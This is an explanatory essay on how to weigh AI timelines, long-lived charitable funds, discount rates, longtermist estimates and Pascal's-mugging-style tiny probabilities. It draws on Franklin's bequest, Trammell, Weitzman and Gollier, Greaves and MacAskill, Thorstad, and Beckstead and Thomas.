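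Preventing a coup in the United States may be an exception to the general advice, judging by Taylor's own figures. It counts as trajectory work, but she thinks the danger is greatest in 2027. Removing all of that danger would raise the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power by 18.7 points in 2027 and by 2.5 points in 2045. Multiplied by her other three factors, the gain is about ten times as large in 2027. It would be larger in 2045 only if the chance of avoiding a takeover in 2027 were less than a tenth of the chance in 2045. Nobody could remove the whole danger by 2027, but someone who works on preventing coups probably shouldn't follow the general advice.

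### Adding the probabilities

MacAskill and Taylor deliberately leave out how likely each date is. The table below multiplies their recalculated values by the probabilities in two forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's from early 2026 and Ord's. It applies the 2027 value to arrivals before 2029, the 2035 value to arrivals from 2029 to about 2037, and the 2045 value to later arrivals. Each percentage is that period's share of the total benefit for someone who could reduce takeover risk equally in all three periods.

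| Forecast | Values | Before 2029 | 2029 to about 2037 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Probabilities alone | 28% | 48% | 24% |
| Kokotajlo | Taylor | 26% | 58% | 16% |
| Kokotajlo | MacAskill | 22% | 59% | 18% |
| Ord | Probabilities alone | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Ord | Taylor | 10% | 52% | 37% |
| Ord | MacAskill | 8% | 52% | 40% |

The results depend much more on which forecast is used than on which author's values are used. An early arrival deserves somewhat more weight than a late one under Kokotajlo's probabilities, while a late arrival deserves four or five times as much weight as an early one under Ord's. With either author's values included, the middle period ranks first on both forecasts. For an early arrival to match it, a person would have to reduce the risk by 2.2 times as much on Kokotajlo's forecast with Taylor's values, and by 6.3 times as much on Ord's with MacAskill's.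 These thresholds are far higher than the 29% and 54% that apply when the dates are equally likely.

These periods are crude. Most of the arrivals in Kokotajlo's middle period come before 2033, so the 2035 value may not suit them, and Ord's last period includes arrivals in the next century. Both forecasts also concern somewhat different events from the automation of AI research. Still, it is hard to justify a wager on long timelines with the values in the table. Someone who gives a late arrival a 5% chance needs 19 times as much leverage in that case to justify the wager, and both authors think a future without takeover is worth less in 2045 than in 2035. Any large multiplier would have to come from how much more the work could achieve.

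### Replies and a later estimate

The note attracted little debate. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, agreed and thought that people neglect medium and long timelines, perhaps because of social pressures.

Commenters on Ord's essay raised more serious objections to the same ideas. One thought most people should focus on short timelines because dangerous situations usually offer more leverage and people think more practically about events that are close. This commenter also expected work on short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, but work on long timelines to be less useful if AI comes early. They took most seriously the counterargument that much of the effort should go into improving the future, and that this work has more leverage on longer timelines. They doubted both claims but were very uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor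 are only tentative about the second claim, so they and the commenter disagree less than it seems.

Another commenter complained that research on problems other than alignment almost never explains how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. The best answer the commenter had found was to pause AI. This is a fair challenge to trajectory work, because a good plan for AI arriving in 2045 won't help if AI arrives in 2027, unless someone can delay it long enough to carry out the plan.

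*Timelines to what?*, a later essay from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, multiplies probabilities by leverage directly. It starts from the dates of the most important decisions about AI, which may come well before or after any technical milestone. Ryan Greenblatt gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, but he puts 40% of the importance of these decisions after 2036. The essay then counts work on decisions before 2029 three times as heavily, and work on decisions after 2036 a third as heavily.

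| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Applying the weights makes the least important period the most important one. The author says the weights may be "totally wrong", because they come from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. They also reflect neglect and how precisely people can aim their work, not the value of the future. If respondents did not already allow for that value, also multiplying by Taylor's figures lowers the share before 2029 from 44% to about 40%, while using MacAskill's lowers it to about 35%.

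The author applies the leverage weights to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year of work until the end of 2036, and would make no difference after that. Without the weights, going straight to work scores 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.60, and the degree scores 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63. With the weights, going straight to work scores 0.87 and the degree scores 0.61.

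The degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years, so the student doesn't have to believe that it counts three times as much. Dividing the threefold weight by MacAskill's ratio between 2035 and 2027 still leaves 1.9, which is above that threshold. The degree is at least flexible, because it remains useful if nothing decisive happens before 2029. Research aimed at a distant date is riskier, as the author notes, because more people will be working on the problem by then and today's researchers have to guess what the world will look like.

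## Funds and futures that may last for centuries

Money is easier to save than a research plan for a distant date, because whoever holds the money later can decide how to use it. Benjamin Franklin tried to make a bequest last two hundred years. In June 1789 he added a codicil to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he made his fortune. In *Franklin's Will*, he writes that he had first meant to leave £2,000 towards making the Schuylkill navigable, but decided that the sum would do little for such a large project and that nobody was likely to start it for many years.

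Each city had to lend its £1,000 at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship and could find two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan. They could borrow between £15 and £60, and had to repay a tenth of the loan each year so that the managers could lend the money again. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another century, by which time it would have grown to £4,061,000. The city would get about a quarter of that and the state the rest. Franklin admitted that it might be "a vain fancy" to expect the plan to run without interruption.

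The loans soon went wrong. By 1837, 112 people owed money to the Philadelphia fund, and 19 of them had repaid nothing, in some cases after 34 years. In Boston, factories replaced the workshops that apprentices had hoped to open. According to Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*, demand for loans had almost disappeared by the middle of the century, so the managers put the money into savings accounts and a life insurance company. Greaney (1993) writes in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*, a ruling by the highest court in Massachusetts, that they made their last loan to a married apprentice in about 1886.

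By July 1891 Boston's £1,000, or about $4,444, had grown to more than $391,000. The growth rate of about 4.6% a year was close to Franklin's 5%, but over a century the difference left the fund a third below his forecast. Lawsuits held up the city's share until 1904. That money then paid for a technical school, which opened in 1908 with a matching gift from the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. The roughly $100,000 that stayed in the fund grew about 3.9% a year, to $4,646,613.

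Philadelphia ended up with $2,256,952. The newspaper columnist DeLeon (1993) reported that its managers had gone on lending to individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the last fifty years. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) reports that the two funds together held $6.5 million in 1991, compared with the $36 million that Franklin had forecast. Prices had also risen a great deal. A historian interviewed for *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) thought that £2,000 in 1790 might have bought as much as $1 million did in 1990. By that rough comparison, the final payout was worth about 6.5 times the original gift, although the number of dollars had grown about 730 times. This excludes the payments made after the first century.

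Franklin's timetable survived better than his purpose, thanks to the courts. In 1958 Massachusetts tried to give the Boston fund to the technical school immediately, partly because of the technological race with the Soviet Union. A 1977 bill would have promised it to Boston University. The state's highest court stopped both plans, even though the loans to craftsmen had ended long before. In Philadelphia, the mayor suggested spending the money on a party with the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, a judge gave most of it to high-school graduates going into trades, crafts and applied sciences, which is close to what Franklin wanted. The Franklin Institute, a science museum, says in *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* that it received $850,000.

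### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell thinks that many more donors should save for the distant future. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) examines how much a donor should spend now and how much they should invest. Trammell also explained the argument in an interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). The US stock market has returned over 7% a year after inflation for the past century. At that rate money doubles about every ten years and grows nearly a thousandfold in a hundred.

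Growth alone doesn't justify waiting, because helping people also becomes more expensive as they get richer. Trammell argues that investments nearly always grow faster than this cost, since most people are impatient. Suppose investments return 6% a year and the cost of giving someone the same benefit rises by 4%. Ordinary investors accept the two-point difference as compensation for waiting. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live doesn't need that compensation, so each year of waiting lets them do about 2% more good. After a century the money does nearly seven times as much good, and after two centuries about 45 times as much.

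Trammell tested the argument on an intentionally poor way to spend money. He imagined that poverty disappears and that a fund eventually gives its money to ordinary investors in rich countries. After 279 years, such investors are 250 times richer than today's, but the fund, growing at 4.4% a year, is 165,000 times larger. He calculated that the gift would then do more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. This assumes that extra money still makes people better off when they are hundreds of times richer than similar people have ever been.

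Trammell is unsure about that, but he thinks nearly all the value of waiting comes from the unlikely case in which people discover how to turn huge sums into a lot of extra welfare. His other reasons for waiting are less speculative. Later donors will know more, just as we know about malaria nets, while donors two centuries ago didn't know about germs. They may also live at a more important time, when money can achieve more.

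The argument depends on other people being impatient. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models two donors who support the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest cases, the impatient donor pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything later. A law that forces the patient donor to spend some of their money each year can then be almost as bad for them as confiscation, if impatient donors control most of the cause's money. The model assumes that both donors can keep investing at a constant rate of return forever.

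*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a donor gives them $10 billion now and they put it in a stock fund that grows at 7% a year, they will have $8.68 trillion after a century, the same as the donor would have had by investing it. If they would rather spend it now, the donor who waits is overruling them. Trammell could reply that people today give too little weight to their descendants, who have no say. That reply seems right, but it makes patient philanthropy a way of helping different people, and a donor who mainly wants to help those alive now should give now.

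### What can end a fund

A fund can lose everything in a war or a revolution. Past returns can make this look less likely than it is, because people tend to study stock markets that survived, such as the American one, and forget that investors in Russia and Germany lost nearly everything. A larger fund may also attract more people who want to seize it. Robert Wiblin, one of Trammell's interviewers, suggests that the managers could split it into several funds. Trammell adds that a larger fund would have more money to protect itself.

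Later managers may also have different values from the founders. Wiblin and colleagues discuss ScotsCare, a charity set up four centuries ago for poor Scots in London. It has kept its purpose, but nobody knows whether the founder cared about Scots specifically or was just responding to a problem of the time. Conversely, a fund may stay faithful to bad values, as the Rhodes scholarships would have if they had kept their original restriction to white Christian men. Trammell has no estimate of how quickly institutions drift from their aims, partly because the aims were often vague to begin with.

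Franklin's funds survived, but many old charitable endowments did not. Participants in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* disagree about what the failure of many *waqfs*, Islamic charitable endowments, implies for new endowments. One of them points out that a new endowment could have some real chance of lasting a thousand years even if a vast number have failed. A small chance can matter a great deal when the fund grows for that long, but the argument for such a fund may then rest on a probability that can barely be tested against the historical record.

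Transformative AI could make a fund useless much sooner. It might kill everyone, make people so rich that they need no charity, or help someone take over the economy and ignore existing property rights. Under most of the forecasts discussed earlier, it would probably arrive long before a hundred-year fund pays out. AI could also make investments grow much faster, which would help a fund that keeps its property and still has something useful to buy.

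If investors expect a 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that wipes them out, they should demand returns about one percentage point higher, which would also compensate the patient donor. The donor would not be compensated if investors failed to anticipate the risk, or if AI made the donor's money useless for charity but left other investors free to enjoy theirs, because those investors would have no reason to demand a higher return.

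### When the tail takes over

Suppose a fund grows at a steady rate g, and the event that would end its usefulness has a constant hazard rate h. The fund is e^(gt) times its original size after t years, and the chance that the event has not happened by then is e^(−ht). A donor who plans to spend the money in year t can therefore expect, on average, a useful sum of

e^(gt) × e^(−ht) = e^((g − h)t)

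times the original gift. If g is larger than h, this keeps rising with time, so waiting is always better. If h is larger, the donor should spend at once.

Now suppose the managers can see the event coming and spend everything just before it. To find the fund's expected size at that moment, we multiply its size at each date by the chance that the event comes then, and add up the results:

∫ h × e^(−ht) × e^(gt) dt = h / (h − g)

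The integral runs from now to infinity, and the answer holds only when h is larger than g. Otherwise the total has no finite limit. The next table is for a fund that grows at 5% a year.

| Hazard rate | Expected size when the event comes | Median size |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.33 times the original | 1.19 times |
| 10% | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| 6% | 6 times | 1.78 times |
| 5% | No finite limit | 2 times |
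| 1% | No finite limit | 32 times |

At a hazard rate of 5%, the fund's expected size is infinite, but half the time it does not double. It has a 1 in 10 chance of growing at least tenfold, a 1 in 100 chance of growing at least a hundredfold, and so on. Each tenfold step adds the same amount to the expected size, and the steps never end. Compound interest and a modest yearly risk can therefore produce an infinite expected value without the infinite reward that Pascal needed.

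In practice, nobody knows the hazard rate. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 95% chance that it is 10% a year and a 5% chance that it is 0.5%. The longer the fund lasts without the event, the more likely the lower rate becomes.

| Years from now | Chance that the event has not happened | If it has not, chance that the hazard rate is 0.5% | Expected useful size of the fund (1 = original gift) |
|---|---|---|---|
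| 0 | 100% | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 40% | 12% | 0.65 |
| 30 | 9% | 48% | 0.40 |
| 50 | 4.5% | 86% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 3% | 99.9% | 4.5 |
| 200 | 1.8% | Almost 100% | 405 |

A donor who plans to spend the money in 30 years expects only 40% as much value as from spending it now. The expected value returns to its starting level after about 66 years and then grows without limit, almost entirely because of the slow case, to which the donor gave a 5% chance. After 50 years the slow case makes up about 86% of the remaining probability, but a donor today should not treat that figure as a forecast, because the chance of getting that far is only 4.5%.

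Lowering the 5% probability of the slow case only delays the point at which waiting becomes better than spending now. At 1%, the donor reaches that point after about 102 years, and at one in a million, after about 307 years. Under the formula, waiting is better however small the probability, as long as the donor can wait long enough.

After 307 years of growth at 5% a year, a $1 billion fund would hold more than $4 quadrillion, which is several times all the wealth in the world today. It would run into diminishing returns long before then. The one-in-a-million case therefore fails for practical reasons, but the case with a 5% probability doesn't, because the money only has to grow about 27-fold in 66 years. A donor who rejects that case has to doubt either that the managers will stay faithful for that long or that the slow case deserves a 5% probability.

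### Discount rates for the distant future

Governments face a similar problem when they compare costs now with benefits much later. They use a discount rate, which works like an interest rate in reverse. At 5% a year, £105 next year is worth £100 today. Over centuries, small differences in the rate greatly change what a benefit is worth today, and nobody knows what the right rate will be.

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the far-distant future should be discounted at the lowest possible rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% forever. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £368,000 today at 1% and about £900 at 7%. The average is about £184,000, nearly all of it from the 1% case. A constant rate of 1.7% would give the same value, although the average of the two possible rates is 4%. For benefits further in the future, the effective rate falls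 towards 1%.

The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite result. He calculated how much a pound invested today would become, rather than what a future benefit is worth today. After 100 years, £1 grows to £2.72 at 1% and about £1,097 at 7%, an average of £550. A project that costs £1 now must then return at least £550 in a century to be worth doing, which implies a discount rate of 6.3%. Over longer periods, this rate rises towards 7%.

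| Years ahead | Effective rate, averaging present values (Weitzman) | Effective rate, averaging future values (Gollier) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 200 | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| 500 | 1.1% | 6.9% |

Under Weitzman's method, a benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth £184,000 today. Under Gollier's, it is worth about £1,800. Economists call this disagreement the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle, and Gollier and Weitzman resolved it together in a 2010 paper. If investments return 7% for a century, people will be far richer than if returns are low, and an extra pound will matter much less to them. Once the calculation allows for this, the two methods agree. Gollier and Weitzman concluded that when uncertainty about the discount rate persists, the rate for the distant future should fall towards its lowest possible value.

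If patient donors don't know how fast their fund will grow, the highest growth rate they consider possible will dominate its expected size, as it does in Gollier's sum. But the futures with the fastest growth may be the ones in which everyone is rich and the money does the least good. Donors therefore need to average the good the fund would do across possible futures, rather than its size.

The UK Treasury turned declining rates into an official rule. The 2003 edition of its Green Book, the guide that officials use to assess public spending, set these rates:

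| Years ahead | Discount rate |
|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% |
| 126–200 | 2.0% |
| 201–300 | 1.5% |
| More than 300 | 1.0% |

The 2022 edition kept the same rates for the first 125 years. Under the 2003 schedule, a benefit of £1 million in 200 years is worth about £6,200 today, compared with about £1,000 at a constant 3.5%. The Treasury gave uncertainty about the future as the main reason for lowering the rates over time.

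This shows that an institution can agree on a rule for very distant outcomes without settling which forecast is correct. But the rule doesn't cover tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. It also gives endless benefits a finite value. At its lowest rate, 1%, a benefit of £1 a year for ever is worth only about £100 when it begins. The standard 3.5% rate already includes about one percentage point for catastrophes that could wipe out a policy's benefits. If the true yearly risk were 1%, a fund would have only a 13% chance of lasting 200 years, as Franklin's did.

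### The length of humanity's future

The longest-lasting thing people today might influence is humanity's survival. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. They estimate that there will be about 100 trillion future lives if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species and stays on Earth. Settling other planets or creating conscious digital minds could raise this number by many orders of magnitude.

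The largest scenarios account for most of the expected number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 expected lives. They think any reasonable estimate of the total is at least 10^24, but they don't want their argument to depend on tiny chances of speculative futures, so they repeat their calculations with 10^18 and with the Earth-only figure of 10^14.

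They then estimate what $100 achieves. Spent on malaria bednets, it saves about 0.025 lives. The next table gives their results for three ways of protecting the future. The second column, calculated from their inputs, gives the chance that the whole programme prevents a catastrophe.

| Programme and cost | Chance that it prevents the catastrophe | Lives per $100, if 10^24 to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
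|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids, $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics, $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety, $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI safety beats bednets on all three estimates. It is also the only one of the three programmes whose chance of success is above Lewis's cautious line of 1 in a million. But its figures have the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred of them. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for this. A planner who wants better evidence could choose the asteroid programme, since astronomers have good data on asteroids, but its chance of saving humanity is so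 small that it looks thoroughly Pascalian.

Greaves and MacAskill add that society could save its money, as Trammell suggests, in a national fund that pays out whenever a good enough opportunity appears. They think this makes their case harder to refute, because a critic must show that nothing useful can be done now or at any later time.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney examined a different difficulty in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). Even if we save humanity from one disaster, a later event may cancel the benefit, for instance by causing extinction anyway. Let r be the yearly chance of such an event. If humanity stays the same size and each year is worth v, the expected value of saving it is

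v / r

If humanity spreads through space at a constant speed, the volume it can settle grows with the cube of time. The expected value is then proportional to

6 / r^4

The second formula is extremely sensitive to r. Suppose we think r is 1 in 1,000 but allow a one-in-a-million chance that it is 1 in 100,000. If humanity stays the same size, the unlikely case adds almost nothing to the expected value. If humanity spreads through space, the unlikely case is worth 100 million times as much as the likely one, so it contributes about 100 times as much to the expected value.

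Tarsney concluded that the case for longtermism looks strong if we simply maximise expected value and are willing to act on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, but that on some plausible views about the world it depends heavily on those tiny chances. People who reject fanaticism, the view that a small enough chance of a large enough good beats any sure good, would then have to defend longtermism with arguments that rely on larger probabilities.

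David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a dangerous future is also likely to be a short one. Suppose every century carries the same risk r of extinction and is worth v if humanity survives it. Getting through this century is then worth

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v / r

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. The benefit is f × r × v / r, which equals f × v. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century, whatever the level of risk. If the risk is high, there is more to remove, but whatever we save will probably not last long.

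This has a large effect on the figures for AI safety. Assume 10 billion lives per century, as in the Earth-only estimate, and keep Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about what $1 billion achieves:

| Risk of extinction in every century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Lives per $100 spent on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 |

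If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, AI safety is only twice as good as bednets, and the numbers are far too rough to settle a difference that small. So people who think extinction is very likely can't also assume that saving humanity this time gives it a million more years, unless they believe the risk will soon fall and stay low. Some do believe this, because they think we are living through a "time of perils" that will end once humanity has settled other planets or learned to control its most dangerous technology. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect this.

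But even a modest chance that the risk will fall restores much of the argument. Suppose we give a 95% probability to a risk of 20% in every century and a 5% probability to the risk falling to 0.01% per century after this one. The expected future is then about 505 centuries instead of 5, and $100 spent on AI safety saves about five lives. About 99% of that value comes from the low-risk case. Unlike the fund, this case stops mattering if we think it unlikely enough. If its probability is below about 1 in 2,000, it contributes less than the high-risk case, and $100 saves less than 0.1 lives. We can't tell from history whether the probability is that low, because our species has survived natural dangers for more than 200,000 years but has no such record with dangers of its own making.

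## Why no general rule for tiny probabilities has been accepted

Philosophers have not agreed on when to stop multiplying small probabilities by the value of the outcome, so planners have to argue over each one. Several rules have been proposed, but each has a serious drawback, and a short proof shows that no rule can avoid all such drawbacks.

### Pascal's mugging

The problem arises even with finite payoffs. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

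Bigger threats are less believable, but Yudkowsky worried that their probability may not fall fast enough to offset the greater harm. Solomonoff induction, a formal method of assigning probabilities, gives a hypothesis a probability of roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Writing the number of victims with one more arrow adds only a few symbols to the program, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger one. Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to reason this way would take the stranger's threat seriously, even though a person would dismiss it.

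Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the puzzle into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal turns down a promise of 2,000 times his money, because he doubts that the mugger has that much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal gives him a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of having them and keeping his word, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for a wallet worth one. The expected gain is

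(10^18 / 10^16) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal puts no limit on the value of happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought that such threats cancel out, since refusing to pay might be just as likely to save the victims as to kill them. Another answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and that with stakes this large, even a slight difference decides the matter. A third objected that anyone who takes such threats seriously can be exploited by whoever names a big enough number. That is a good practical reason to refuse, but it doesn't show where the calculation goes wrong.

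The puzzle also works without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why the puzzle is so hard to resolve. In its example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

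| Trades accepted | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 2,995 | 10^2,995 | 5% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 in 10^22 |

Every trade looks good, but someone who accepts all of them swaps a certain year of life for almost certain death that night.

The general argument has four steps:

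1. Start with any good outcome that is certain.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
3. Repeat the trade until the probability is as small as you like.
4. If A is better than B whenever A is better than something that is better than B, the final gamble is better than the sure outcome.

The argument's conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, and reaching it requires only finite payoffs. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny step 2 or step 4. Beckstead and Thomas call denying step 2 timidity. Denying step 4 means accepting that "better than" is not transitive.

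This has been proved without assuming that people should maximise expected value. The proof doesn't show which of the three options to accept, and people choose between them mostly by which consequences they find least absurd.

Denying step 4 leaves you open to exploitation. If you prefer each new ticket to the one before but prefer the first to the last, a dealer can trade you through the whole series and back to the first ticket, charging a small fee for each trade. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this option, but they think it would be reasonable to become more confident in it after seeing the problems with the others.

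Timidity has drawbacks even at ordinary odds. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Someone improves the prize so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except in the 1% of wins when the mechanism fails and only 999 are saved. The next improvement saves 100,000, or 998 if the mechanism fails. After 1,000 improvements, a win saves 10^1003 lives, or none if the mechanism fails. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, and each step looked clearly worthwhile. A timid person must refuse some series of steps like this one.

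Fanaticism has another problem besides the mugger. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Whatever you win, you would rather give it back and play again, even though the new game is no better than the one you just played. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical view allows a similar game, including views that don't use expected value. A fanatic must therefore give up at least one of two very plausible principles. The first is that if one gamble is better than every possible result of another, it is better than the other gamble. The second is that if one gamble turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.

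### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this rule, which justifies refusing the mugger because he is so unlikely to keep his promise.

Monton argues from the fact that we only live once. The usual case for expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions, but nobody lives long enough for gambles with tiny chances to average out. Someone who takes a separate one-in-a-million gamble every day for 80 years has only about a 3% chance of ever winning. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) finds this argument persuasive for decisions about one's own life but less so for moral decisions, because the state of the world depends on the choices of very many people. If a million people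 each take one such gamble, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them wins.

Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so a reasonable rule must let people round tiny ones down to zero. Wilkinson replies that the cutoff would then need a margin of error too. If people may ignore any probability below some small ε, they should also be allowed to ignore any below 2ε, then 3ε, until they may ignore them all. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 forum post, tries to base a cutoff on an assumption behind expected utility theory but acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains.

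AI timelines show a worse problem, which is that the result of ignoring small probabilities can depend on how we divide up time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that transformative AI arrives in a particular thousand-year period, spread evenly across it, and we ignore anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. The chance for any single year is 1 in 20,000, so we would ignore every year taken separately but not the period as a whole.

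| How we group the dates | Chance for each group | Below 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole thousand years | 5% | No |
| Centuries | 0.5% | No |
| Decades | 0.05% | No |
| Years | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| Days | About 1 in 7 million | Yes |

If we list the years separately, we ignore all thousand and lose the whole 5%. As with Lewis's road crossings, a lower cutoff doesn't help.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a repair they call tail discounting. We rank all the outcomes by value, instead of ignoring unlikely ones one at a time. We then ignore the best outcomes if the chance of doing at least that well is below ε, and the worst if the chance of doing at least that badly is below ε. (The ignored outcomes can still break ties.) If a project does the same amount of good whichever year AI arrives, the chance of getting that good is 5%, however we group the years. If a later date always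 brings more good, we ignore only the last two years, which together have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

But the cutoff still produces strange choices. Saving one life with a probability just above it is at least as good as saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it. And just above the cutoff, a chance at a large enough prize still beats any sure good. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, a person refuses every long shot at 1 in 100,000 but must accept some at 1.1 in 100,000, which don't seem much less objectionable. One could reply that the cutoff is vague, as many sensible distinctions are. Beckstead and Thomas mention this possibility but don't pursue it.

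A rule of ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't necessarily mean ignoring the distant future. According to a forum summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she thinks the rule protects people from Pascal's mugging without defeating longtermism.

### Limiting how valuable anything can be

The mugger gets his way because he can always promise more. If value has an upper limit, he eventually runs out of useful promises. Suppose the value of x extra years of happy life is

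x / (x + 1,000,000)

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. One happy day is then worth about 2.7 billionths. Even an unlimited number of years, at 1 in 10 quadrillion, is worth at most a tenth of a quadrillionth, so Pascal keeps his wallet. Someone who maximises the expected value of this formula would also stop trading with the devil after nine trades, holding a ticket for a billion years with a 99.1% chance of working. That seems a very sensible place to stop. Views like this also avoid the St Petersburg problem, because no game can be worth more than the limit.

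Beckstead and Thomas give an example of what goes wrong near the limit. Suppose one fair coin gives you 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, while another gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the limit, you should choose the first coin to avoid a 50% chance of one extra second of misery. That choice is much harder to accept than stopping after nine trades.

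The limit is also less plausible when the good is other people's lives. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a single life can go on too long, but the billionth person a vaccine saves matters as much as the first.

A limit on the total value of the world makes our choices depend on people we can't affect. Suppose the value of N billion good lives is N / (N + 1), and we can either add 1 billion lives for certain or take a 10% chance of adding 100 billion.

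| Good lives elsewhere | Gain from the sure billion | Expected gain from the 10% chance | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.099 | The sure billion |
| 1,000 billion in a distant galaxy | 0.0000010 | 0.0000091 | The 10% chance |

The distant galaxy reverses the decision even though we can neither reach it nor change anything in it. Wilkinson makes the same objection with ancient Egypt. If the value of the lives lived there affects which option is best today, funders might have to consult an Egyptologist before spending anything. A defender of the limit could reply that facts about the rest of the world often affect how much a contribution matters. That is true when the contribution interacts with the things those facts describe, but in these examples it does not interact with the galaxy or ancient Egypt.

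### Distrusting large claims

Perhaps the mistake is to take the mugger's estimate literally. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should combine an estimate of how much good something does with a prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should be to the prior.

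The mathematics is simple if both follow a bell curve. Suppose the typical action does 0 units of good, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that a certain action does x units. If the claim's standard error is as large as the claim itself, the adjusted estimate is

x / (1 + x²)

A claim of 1 unit becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 becomes 0.001. Under these assumptions, the mugger makes his offer less attractive by promising more.

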